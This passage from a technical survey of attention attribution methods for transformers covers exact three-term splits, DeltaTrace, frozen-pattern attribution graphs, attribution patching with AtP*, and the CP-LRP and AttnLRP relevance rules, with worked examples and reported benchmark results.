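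On average, the weight term made up 29.2% of the combined size of the four terms, the value term 25.7%, the direct reading 25.1% and the interaction 20.0%. From early to late layers, the weight term's share fell from 31.9% to 27.8% and the value term's rose from 21.8% to 28.4%. These are shares of the terms' lengths as vectors. They don't measure how much each term moved the output, because the terms partly cancel.

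Much of this cancellation was between the interaction and the value term, which had a cosine similarity of −0.729. Some opposition is expected in this setup because the worked examples received about 30% of the attention on average, so the total weight on the question's own tokens had to fall. The value term counts changes in those tokens' values at the old, higher weights, and the interaction subtracts the excess. If the examples had reduced all the other weights by the same proportion, the two terms would have pointed in exactly opposite directions. Two prompts of equal length, with tokens that line up, might show less opposition.

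### Predicting the effect of an edit

Huang and colleagues tested whether keeping the interaction improves predictions about a model's answers. While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that it doesn't have to compute them again. They edited this store and left the query alone. If an edit changes the score of position j by δ_j, the new weight is exactly

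a′_j = a_j exp(δ_j) / Σ_m a_m exp(δ_m)

and the change in the head's output is

Δo = Σ_j (a′_j − a_j)(v_j − o) + Σ_j a_j Δv_j + Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) Δv_j

These are the same three terms as before, with the new weights calculated from the changes in score. In the worked example, raising the second position's score by about 2.23 changes the weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.7). The formula uses the whole softmax, so it gives a weight term of 2.0. An estimate based on the slope of the softmax at the old scores gives only 1.43.

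The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks. In the retrieval task, the prompt listed eight numbered entities, each labelled A or B, and the model had to give the label of one of them. In the sentiment task, the prompt gave eight labelled film-review snippets, and the model had to label a ninth. Each prompt had a partner with flipped labels, and in the retrieval task the partner also rearranged the entity numbers.

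For each of eight spans in a prompt, Huang and colleagues replaced the stored keys, the stored values, or both with those of the partner prompt. These three edits and an unedited control make up the four-run design, with each run continued through to the model's answer. They tested six combinations of model, task and layer, each with 32 prompt pairs and eight spans per pair, which gave 4,608 edited runs, and another 512 runs with weaker edits brought the total to 5,120.

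They measured how each edit changed the difference between the logits for A and B. To predict this change, they multiplied the formula's result for the attention output by a gradient from the unedited run, which estimates how the logit difference responds to small changes in that output. The table gives the average error, in thousandths of a logit, when both keys and values changed. The "leading part" is an approximation of the interaction that is accurate for small edits. In the worked example, it would be 1.07 instead of 1.5.

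| Model, task and layer | Predicting no change | No interaction | Leading part | Full interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, retrieval, layer 18 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| 0.5B, sentiment, layer 18 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B, retrieval, layer 14 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1.5B, retrieval, layer 21 | 99.0 | 107.9 | 87.7 | 7.8 |
| 1.5B, sentiment, layer 14 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
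| 1.5B, sentiment, layer 21 | 108.5 | 109.6 | 80.7 | 4.5 |

Including the full interaction reduced the error by a factor of more than nine in every row. At layer 21, where the edits had by far the largest effects, adding the separate key and value effects predicted the result worse than assuming no change. The average size of the interaction there was slightly larger than that of the total effect, so it must often have cancelled much of the other two terms.

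The interaction matters most for large edits because it is a product of two changes. Making the score and value changes in the worked example ten times smaller reduces the interaction from 29% of the total change to about 3.5%. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with partial edits at layer 21 of the retrieval task. At a tenth of full strength, the error was 0.24 thousandths of a logit with the leading part and 0.17 with the full interaction. These errors rose to 13.1 and 2.3 at half strength, and to 87.7 and 7.8 at full strength.

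The error with the full interaction also grew, because only the change in the attention output is exact, while the prediction for the answer still relies on a gradient from the unedited run, which becomes less accurate as edits get larger. The tests also cover only one family of small models. The 0.5B model got 47% of the retrieval questions right, no better than guessing between A and B, so its tiny effects are weak evidence of how a model solves the task. The 1.5B results are more informative because that model answered 97% of the retrieval questions and 88% of the sentiment questions correctly.

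The weight term doesn't divide neatly either when several things change the scores. The position-dependent rotation of keys, which Qwen models also use, turns some pairs of numbers in a key quickly and others slowly. Huang and colleagues shifted the fast pairs, the medium-speed pairs and both together, leaving the values alone. The score changes from the two groups added up exactly to the joint change, but the changes in attention output did not. The mismatch was 3% to 9% of the joint change in output for a shift of 16 positions, and 16% to 27% for 128. The softmax therefore creates interactions between score changes even when the values stay fixed.

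### DeltaTrace: an equal split at every step

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete attribution method on the equal split. The method estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the log-probability of a fixed response, including the model's reasoning. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-sequence token, then divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens.

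For attention, the rule uses the mean of each weight and each value over the two runs:

Δo = Σ_j ā_j Δv_j + Σ_j Δa_j v̄_j

In the worked example, the mean weights are (0.55, 0.45) and the mean values are (1.5, 7). The rule attributes 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.35 to the values and −0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 2.75 to the weights. Averaging over both orders gives the same results. Some relevance-propagation methods, which pass credit backwards through a network, also split it equally between the two factors of a product.

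DeltaTrace applies the same rule to the product of queries and keys, and to gated feed-forward neurons. In the gated neuron from the previous section, one factor rises from 2 to 3 and the other from 1 to 4, so the rule assigns 2.5 of the total increase of 10 to the first factor and 7.5 to the second. DeltaTrace uses a different exact rule for the softmax, based on the change in each weight divided by the change in its logarithm. It combines these rules backwards from the response to the prompt to give each token a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to the measured difference.

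DeltaTrace uses a two-cause Shapley split for each product, but its token scores are not Shapley values. Computing Shapley values for the tokens would require averaging over the orders in which they could be masked, and the number of orders grows factorially with prompt length. DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They mainly compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces the sources of long responses. The RISE measure masks tokens in order of their attribution scores and records how quickly the response becomes less likely. The MAS measure also checks whether the fall in likelihood matches the share of attribution already masked. Lower scores are better on both. Among seven methods, DeltaTrace had the best RISE on ten tasks and the best MAS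 on eleven. Its largest RISE improvement over FlashTrace was on maths problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349.

It lost to FlashTrace on tasks that asked the model to look up several keys in a long text:

| Keys to look up | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace | MAS: FlashTrace | MAS: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
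| 8 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 |

On the same three tasks, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens included more of the sentences containing the answers than FlashTrace's did. With eight keys, DeltaTrace found 13.6% of that evidence and FlashTrace found 7.7%. Which method is better when a response draws on many separate facts therefore depends on the kind of test. Results on the newer Qwen3.5-9B were similar, with FlashTrace again having the better RISE on all three tasks and the better MAS with eight keys.

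The masking tests may also favour DeltaTrace, because they use the same end-of-sequence token as its comparison run. They compare whole methods, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from splitting the interaction equally.

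## Freezing the attention pattern

The most common workaround is to record the attention weights a_ij on one run and treat them as constants. A head's output Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j is then linear in its input vectors x_j, so contributions through the head are as easy to compute as those through a feed-forward unit.

Freezing the attention pattern keeps the value term of the exact split and drops the other two. In the worked example, this accounts for 1.6 of the 5.1 increase and omits the 3.5 that depended on changes in the attention weights.

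In 2021, Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns to divide the study of transformers into two problems: what a model computes given where its heads attend, and why they attend there. Freezing helps only with the first. Dunefsky and colleagues freeze the patterns to trace transcoder features backwards, and CP-LRP, a rule for passing relevance back through a network, also relies on freezing.

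### Building an attribution graph

The best-known application is the attribution graph, with which Ameisen and colleagues describe how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active transcoder features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and the logits of likely next tokens, plus some error nodes. To make the effect of one node on another linear, they build a copy of the model for that prompt, the local replacement model, with three changes:

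- Cross-layer transcoder features replace the feed-forward layers. Where the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's output, an error node adds the difference back as a constant.
- The attention patterns keep the values recorded on the prompt.
- The number that each normalisation step divides by also keeps its recorded value.

This copy has exactly the same outputs as the model on the original prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

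The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t is the source's activation times a weight, and the weight is a sum over paths:

A_{s→t} = z_s w_{s→t}

w_{s→t} = Σ_p e_t · (M_p d_s)

Here d_s and e_t are the decoder and encoder vectors from before, and p runs over every route from one to the other that doesn't pass through another feature. M_p is a product with one matrix for each step. A step along the residual stream contributes the identity matrix, and a step through a head from position j to position i contributes a_ij W_OV, with the frozen normalisation folded in. (A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the full formula adds up the paths that start from each of them.)

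In the earlier example, a feature with activation 3 contributed 1.35 to t through one head. Suppose the feature also reaches t through two heads in successive layers, with attention weights 0.6 and 0.5, and the product of the vectors and both OV matrices is 0.4. This second route contributes 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the edge is 1.35 + 0.36 = 1.71.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid having to list the paths by computing the gradient of the target feature's input, with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the outputs of the feed-forward layers. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. One backward pass then gives the weights from every possible source into that target, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning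 removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### Why the edges add up

The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold is applied. The feature's input, the residual stream, is a sum of earlier outputs, and the transcoders split the feed-forward outputs into features and errors. Once the pattern is frozen, each attention output is a linear function of what came before, so we can split it into those earlier terms too. If we repeat this back through the layers, only features, errors, embeddings and constants remain.

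Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the method to models that generate images and write the result with the constants made explicit:

h_t − b = Σ_s A_{s→t}

where h_t is the pre-activation and b collects the bias terms and other contributions that don't come from any source. Without freezing, the attention weights would themselves depend on the sources, and the sum would contain terms that belong to several sources at once. There would be no single correct number to write on each edge.

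The sum holds only for the pre-activation, because the threshold isn't linear. Mazur and colleagues point out that this is useful when a feature's pre-activation is negative. The activation is then zero, but the edges still show what lowered the pre-activation.

Their work also shows how local these graphs are. The main model they study, FLUX.1 [schnell], turns noise into a picture in four steps, using attention to exchange information among 1,024 image patches and 512 text positions. The attention patterns change from step to step, so each graph describes one feature at one step. Building a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.

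An exact sum doesn't show that the graph describes the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. They froze attention in both models for this test, so these discrepancies don't include any error from freezing it.

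### What a frozen graph leaves out

A feature can influence the output by changing where a head attends, but a graph built with frozen attention patterns has no edge for that influence. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they explain the prediction only by the fact that "Sally" appeared earlier.

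Small attention-only models complete such prompts with an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. An earlier head first records at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". The induction head's query at the final "Aunt" then matches that record, and the head's OV circuit copies "Sally". The first "Aunt" affects the prediction only through the QK circuit, by causing the induction head to attend to "Sally".

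Suppose the induction head gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.9 and adds 10 to the "Sally" logit per unit of weight, for a contribution of 9. Suppose also that if we change the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", the match fails and the weight drops to 0.1, which leaves a contribution of 1. The first "Aunt" was therefore responsible for 8 of the 9 units. In the frozen graph, however, its contribution through this match is zero, and all 9 units go to "Sally".

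Anyone who knows about induction heads can fill in that gap, but the second prompt is harder. It is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The main path in the graph runs from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", at the position of the correct answer, to the output "B". The graph doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. If that year had been listed under (A), a similar graph would presumably have shown "A" being copied.

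By searching manually, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and their interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspect that the features draw attention to the right option. But they also consider it possible that the model links the letter "B" to "1945" with some shared label and attends straight to the letter. The graph can't distinguish these explanations, since they differ in how the model chose the position. (QK attributions, which split an attention score between pairs of features, later supplied some of what was missing on both prompts.)

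Because of the same omission, a small total in a frozen graph is weak evidence that a word doesn't matter. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns.

Their validation experiments can't expose the problem either. They suppress or reverse a group of features and check whether later features respond as the graph predicts, but they hold the attention patterns at their original values. As they acknowledge, this almost guarantees that the direct edges pass, and only the indirect effects are a real test. Mazur and colleagues change a feature and let the other layers run as usual, so attention can respond. That is a better test of whether a feature matters, though a successful result doesn't show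 which route the effect took.

### Pattern-preserving ablation

Freezing can also be a deliberate part of an experiment. Ordinary ablation removes a head and lets the rest of the model change in response, so later heads' attention weights may change. Pattern-preserving ablation removes the head but keeps every other head's attention weights as they were, which measures the effect of the content the removed head writes. The difference between the two results is the effect the head has by changing other heads' attention weights.

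Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used this kind of ablation to study why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. They suspected that the cause was specialised heads, such as induction heads, which form around that time. They set each head's attention weights to zero in turn, kept the other heads' original attention, and measured whether the fit to reading times improved.

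In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the heads that behaved most like induction heads improved the fit to one collection of eye-tracking data. Results were mixed across other models and datasets, and Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that specific heads don't account for the decline. But this kind of ablation would leave the induction head's pattern intact, so it would miss the effect of a head like the earlier one in the "Aunt Sally" example, which acts by changing that pattern.

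### How much survives freezing

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured the loss directly by running interventions with attention free and with attention frozen. They tested six models (124 million to 1 billion parameters) on 78 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment and facts about cities. Each task consists of pairs of similar inputs with different answers. They patched the residual stream at one position and layer from the run on one input into the run on the other, and recorded how far the answer moved. Then they repeated the patch with every later attention pattern held at its value from the unpatched run.

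They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a single direction in the residual stream and replaces only the component along it. In the main experiments, they trained the direction to make the other input's answer as likely as possible. The table gives totals over 18,221 combinations of model, task, position and layer.

| Effect measured | Share that freezing removes |
|---|---|
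| replacing the whole state | 0.10 |
| replacing the learned direction | 0.39 |
| the amount by which the learned direction exceeds the whole state | 0.58 |
| the learned direction, at 4,300 sites where the whole state has no significant positive effect | 0.75 |

With the attention pattern frozen, 90% of the whole-state effect remained, as did most of the learned direction's total effect. Changed attention accounted for most of the effect only where the learned direction moved the answer further than the whole state did.

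Replacing part of a state can have a larger effect than replacing all of it. Suppose the two inputs' states differ by (4, 0), and a later head's score for this position rises by 3 for each unit of the second coordinate. Replacing the whole state leaves the score unchanged, because the second coordinate is the same in both inputs. Replacing only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the state by (2, 2), which raises the score by 6. An attention weight of 0.02 then becomes 0.89, although neither input produces the higher score on its own.

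Tanyel and Ayvaz found an example in Qwen2.5-0.5B using a review whose writer "cherished" a film. Replacing the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer 0.09 times as far as switching the entire input did, while the learned direction moved it 0.86 times as far. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09. The share of the effect that freezing removed also varied with the task. On two kinds of long-distance grammatical dependency, the median was 57% to 72%, depending on the model, but on agreement it was only 16% to 26%.

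A learned effect that remains after freezing the attention pattern isn't necessarily genuine. At the last word of another sentence, the learned direction moved the answer by 0.49, although the whole state had almost no effect there, and 0.43 remained after freezing. Learned directions can also produce spurious effects through the later feed-forward layers and the output step.

The figure of 0.90 probably makes freezing look somewhat better than it is. The paired inputs are similar and their regions line up, so attention patterns often differ little between them. The total also includes patches to the final state before the output, where freezing has no effect because no attention follows. Because the total is a sum, gains and losses at different sites can also cancel. In Huang and colleagues' retrieval task, by contrast, freezing would have discarded the large interaction they measured at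 layer 21.

### Steering that works by moving attention

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study a version that adds the vector to a head's queries. If r is the steering vector and λ its strength, the score for source position j changes by

δ_j = λ (r · k_j) / √d_head

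The softmax ignores any amount that it adds to every score, so steering has an effect only if r · k_j differs between positions.

Luo and colleagues studied how this affects tasks unrelated to the steering. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, more so as its strength increased. They tried to prevent this by removing from r the directions along which the keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for 20% of the keys' variance restored performance on reasoning and maths questions, but also eliminated most of the steering effect on truthfulness. A more selective correction, which blocks only shifts from the heavily attended tokens to the others, kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to other tasks by a factor of five to seven.

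This kind of steering would do nothing with a frozen pattern, since the queries affect the output only through the attention weights. Because this follows from the experiment's design, the experiment can't show how much attention matters when someone steers the residual stream, where the added vector also changes the keys, the values and the inputs to feed-forward layers. It does show that moderate shifts in attention can change behaviour and degrade a model's other abilities. An attribution graph of a steered run would record the shifted pattern and treat it as given.

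### Heads with nearly constant patterns

Some heads have nearly the same attention pattern on any text. For example, they may attend to the previous token or to the start of the prompt. Freezing the pattern introduces little error for these heads. If the pattern were constant, a_ij would behave like a parameter, and fixed-weight analysis would hold across prompts for any pair of positions.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested this on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts, left the model's other weights unchanged, and trained a small classifier on top. Replacing every head lowered scores on six language tasks by 8% on average, while replacing half the heads lowered them little or not at all. Scores fell more for the better models. The drop also depended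 on the task. For the smaller RoBERTa, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did something similar with models that generate text. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads, paused training halfway, and measured how much each head's pattern varied across inputs. They then replaced the patterns of the heads that varied least with fixed patterns based on their averages, and continued training. The value and output matrices remained trainable.

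| Heads with a fixed pattern | Increase in perplexity, 124M model | Increase in perplexity, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.49% | 2.03% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and these losses are small. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the loss at 25%. The heads that Li and colleagues selected were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely.

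In the same experiments, fixing 25% of the heads after training had finished raised perplexity by 8.17%, about ten times as much. The small losses in the table therefore depend partly on the rest of the model adapting to the fixed patterns. The larger loss matters more for attribution, because a finished model doesn't adapt when someone fixes its heads to analyse it. Even a head whose pattern varies little may vary on the inputs where its pattern matters. Fixing fewer heads is safer. In Qwen3-4B, fixing 10% of heads without further training lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

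These experiments test whether one fixed attention pattern works for all inputs. This is a stricter condition than in an attribution graph, which freezes each head at the pattern it had on the prompt. A head that fails this test may still be safe to freeze for a small edit to one prompt.

### When to freeze

The exact split gives a rule for a single head. If the weights change by Δa_j and the new value vectors are v′_j, freezing the old weights leaves out Σ_j Δa_j v′_j, the weight term and the interaction together. The argument that limits the interaction also applies here, so the omitted amount along any direction r is at most

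½ Σ_j |Δa_j| × (max_j r · v′_j − min_j r · v′_j)

The first factor is the share of attention that moved, and the second is the spread of the new values along r. In the worked example, half the attention moved and the new values were 2 and 9, so the limit is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, which equals the amount left out by freezing. If 0.02 of the attention had moved, the limit would have been 0.14, which is small compared with the value term of 1.6. Freezing is therefore safe for a head when little attention moves, or when attention moves between positions whose values are nearly the same along r.

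Researchers can check the whole model by making the same edit twice, once letting the attention patterns change and once freezing every later pattern. If the two effects on the answer are close, a graph with frozen attention can account for most of what the edit did. If the frozen effect is much smaller or has the opposite sign, the explanation has to include the attention scores. The ratio of the two effects applies only to that edit, because a larger edit to the same feature may change attention much more.

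The choice of edit matters as much as the ratio. Replacing "Sally" with another name would probably pass, since the induction head would attend to the same position and copy the new name, but replacing the first "Aunt" should fail. Freezing is therefore useful for studying what a head passed on from the positions it attended to, but not why it attended there. For learned directions and steering vectors, the evidence from Tanyel and Ayvaz and from Luo and colleagues justifies running the unfrozen version every time.

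The ratio can be close to one even when two heads change their attention, if those changes cancel. Freezing one layer or one destination position at a time helps to find such cases, and to locate the change when the ratio is low. Tanyel and Ayvaz froze only the attention of the final position, where the model produces its answer. This removed 0.43 of the learned directions' excess effect, compared with 0.58 when they froze every position, so most of the rerouting they found was in the final position's attention.

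## Sending credit through the softmax with gradients and relevance rules

Comparing frozen and unfrozen runs takes new runs for every edit, and a search through a large model may involve billions of edits. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion possible edits in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, if each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt is treated separately. Faster methods run the model once or twice, then pass credit backwards from the output to every component in one sweep. To reach the queries and keys, the credit has to pass through the softmax.

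### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, uses a gradient to estimate what activation patching would find. For an activation n, its value n_other on another prompt, and an output number L, such as the log-probability of the right answer, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (n_other − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The gradient comes from the original prompt. If an activation falls by 2 and L rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the estimated change in L is −0.6. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations for every component in the model, and one backward pass supplies the gradients.

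Queries and keys get estimates too, because the gradient passes through the softmax. But a gradient describes only the slope at one point, and the softmax is nearly flat when a head attends almost entirely to one position. Kramár and colleagues call this saturation.

Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second. The first position's attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997, and its slope with respect to the first score is 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.0003. If a patch lowers that score by 10, the weight drops to 0.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change. The table also shows the same patch in reverse and a larger one.

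| Score gap before and after | Actual change in weight | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| −2 to 8 | +0.88 | +1.05 |
| 8 to −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 |

Swapping the two prompts fixes the first case, because the head isn't saturated at a gap of −2. It doesn't help in the last case, where the head is saturated on both prompts but attends to different positions.

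Misses of this kind matter more than false alarms, because actually patching the highest-ranked components will soon reveal the false alarms, while a query with an estimate near zero is never patched.

### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects the estimate by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward.

1. Run the model on both prompts. Store the keys and attention weights from the original prompt and the queries from the other one.
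2. Combine the new query with the original keys to get new scores, and apply the softmax to get new weights a′_j.
3. Multiply each change in weight by the gradient of L with respect to that weight, and add up the results:

estimated effect = Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) ∂L/∂a_j

In the two-position example, suppose L rises by 5 per unit of weight on the first position and by 1 per unit on the second. The corrected estimate of the change in L is −0.88 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 ≈ −3.5, while ordinary attribution patching gives −0.013.

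Keys take more work to correct, because the queries at every later position read them. Changing one key alters only one score per query, so the new weights follow from the old weights and the change in that score. This takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention, whereas recomputing every affected softmax for each changed key would take time proportional to the cube. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

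Kramár and colleagues tested the correction by patching the attention components of Pythia-12B one at a time, using one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. Ordinary attribution patching had ranked many influential queries and keys far too low, often ones whose replacement moved a lot of attention. The correction moved most of them up. They plot true ranks against estimated ranks but give no single figure for the share of misses the correction removed.

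AtP\* also corrects for effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises L by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, ten times too small. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer. In one test, two of the three largest misses it corrected were neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

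Kramár and colleagues recommend both corrections for a single pair of prompts. For attention components over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction, because cancellation varies between prompts and tends to average out. Neurons usually need neither correction. After the components are ranked, patching random subsets of the low-ranked ones gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the ranking missed. The tests covered Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and only a few sets of prompts. They measured how well the method ranks components, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes.

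The gradient still only approximates the effects that come after the attention weights. AtP\* also treats the key and the value at a position as separate components, so adding their estimates leaves out the interaction between them. Huang and colleagues' 2026 formula has the same basic design but lets keys and values change together. DeltaTrace avoids the softmax's flat slope by using the softmax's measured change between two runs.

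### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Attribution patching explains a difference between two prompts. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output of a single run. It starts from the number to explain, usually a logit, and works backwards. Each unit hands its share of the credit, called its relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear unit with output z = Σ_i x_i w_i and relevance R, input i receives

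R_i = (x_i w_i / z) R

with a tiny constant added to z to avoid dividing by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a unit with relevance 5, they receive 3 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

For a linear unit, multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same shares. In an attention head it doesn't, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show. If the output o of a head is the number to explain, and each value is a single number, the credits that reach the head's inputs sum to

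o + 2 Cov(s, v)

where Cov(s, v) is the covariance between scores and values, with each position weighted by its attention weight. The values receive o, and the queries and keys receive the covariance once each. In the earlier worked example, the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 and the values 1 and 5. The output is then 1.8, the gap between the scores is 1.39, and the covariance is −0.89. The credits sum to 0.03, so almost all of the 1.8 has disappeared.

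### The CP-LRP and AttnLRP rules

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights as constants. Their rule, CP-LRP, gives each value its share of the output:

R(v_j) = (a_j v_j / o) R

Queries and keys receive no credit, just as when the attention pattern is frozen. Implementing the method only requires putting stop-gradients on the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, then multiplying inputs by gradients.

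Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this makes it impossible to attribute anything to queries and keys. Their rule, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product equally between the weight and the value:

R(a_j) = R(v_j) = ½ (a_j v_j / o) R

It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores:

R(s_j) = s_j (R(a_j) − a_j Σ_m R(a_m))

A score is the product of a query and a key, so each gets half of its relevance. In a real head, where values are vectors, a weight's relevance is a sum over the entries of the value vector.

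The table applies both rules to the worked example, with scores of 1.39 and 0 and an output relevance of 1.8.

| Receives credit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| first value | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| second value | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| first score | 0 | −0.44 |
| second score | 0 | 0 |
| total | 1.8 | 0.46 |

The first score gets negative credit because raising it would move the output towards the smaller value. AttnLRP assigns the missing 1.34 to a constant inside the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax still produces equal, nonzero weights when every score is zero, so the scores can't be responsible for all of its output. Earlier rules assigned the whole amount to the scores and produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵ on LLaMA 2.

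An individual score's credit means little by itself. Adding 2 to both scores, from 1.39 and 0 to 3.39 and 2, leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the credits to −1.08 and 0.64, though their total is still −0.44.

The equal split resembles DeltaTrace's, but it divides the whole output instead of a change between two runs. Achtibat and colleagues derive the split as a Shapley value with zero as the baseline for both factors. A head can't reach that baseline because its attention weights always sum to one.

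Saturation is also a problem for AttnLRP. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP amounts to multiplying inputs by gradients, with the gradient halved at every product. The credit that passes through the softmax therefore depends on the softmax's slope. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this credit vanishes when the softmax saturates, leaving only the half that goes to the values.

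In the "Aunt Sally" example, the induction head gave "Sally" a weight of 0.9 and contributed 9 to the logit. Suppose one other position takes the remaining weight and adds nothing. AttnLRP then gives 4.5 to the value at "Sally" and about 1 to the queries and keys together. With a weight of 0.9997, the queries and keys would get about 0.01. Yet breaking the match by changing the first "Aunt" reduced the head's contribution from 9 to 1. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP can send credit back to the first "Aunt", but that credit can be far smaller than the effect of changing the word.

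### Evidence for the two rules

Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting with a blank text and restoring the words in order of relevance. A good ranking makes the model confident in the right answer sooner. On SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, multiplying inputs by gradients scored 0.847. Adding the attention rule alone raised the score to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On IMDB, which contains full reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the improvement therefore came from the treatment of normalisation, which AttnLRP shares, so these results are little evidence for treating attention weights as constant.

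Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on larger models. For LLaMA 2, they removed tokens from most to least relevant and then in reverse. They scored each method by the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area means a better ranking. For the other models, they checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a passage.

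| Test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB reviews, area | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia, area | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Flan-T5-XL, top token in the answer | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, top token in the answer | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Attention accounts for only part of the large gap on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to choose between groups of feed-forward units and has gated feed-forward layers. AttnLRP has rules for these parts as well. On Flan-T5, which has standard attention and no such routing, the gap is only three percentage points. For image models the two methods score almost the same, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax there when speed matters.

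Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement as a test. When a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, the subject should receive much of the credit. The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
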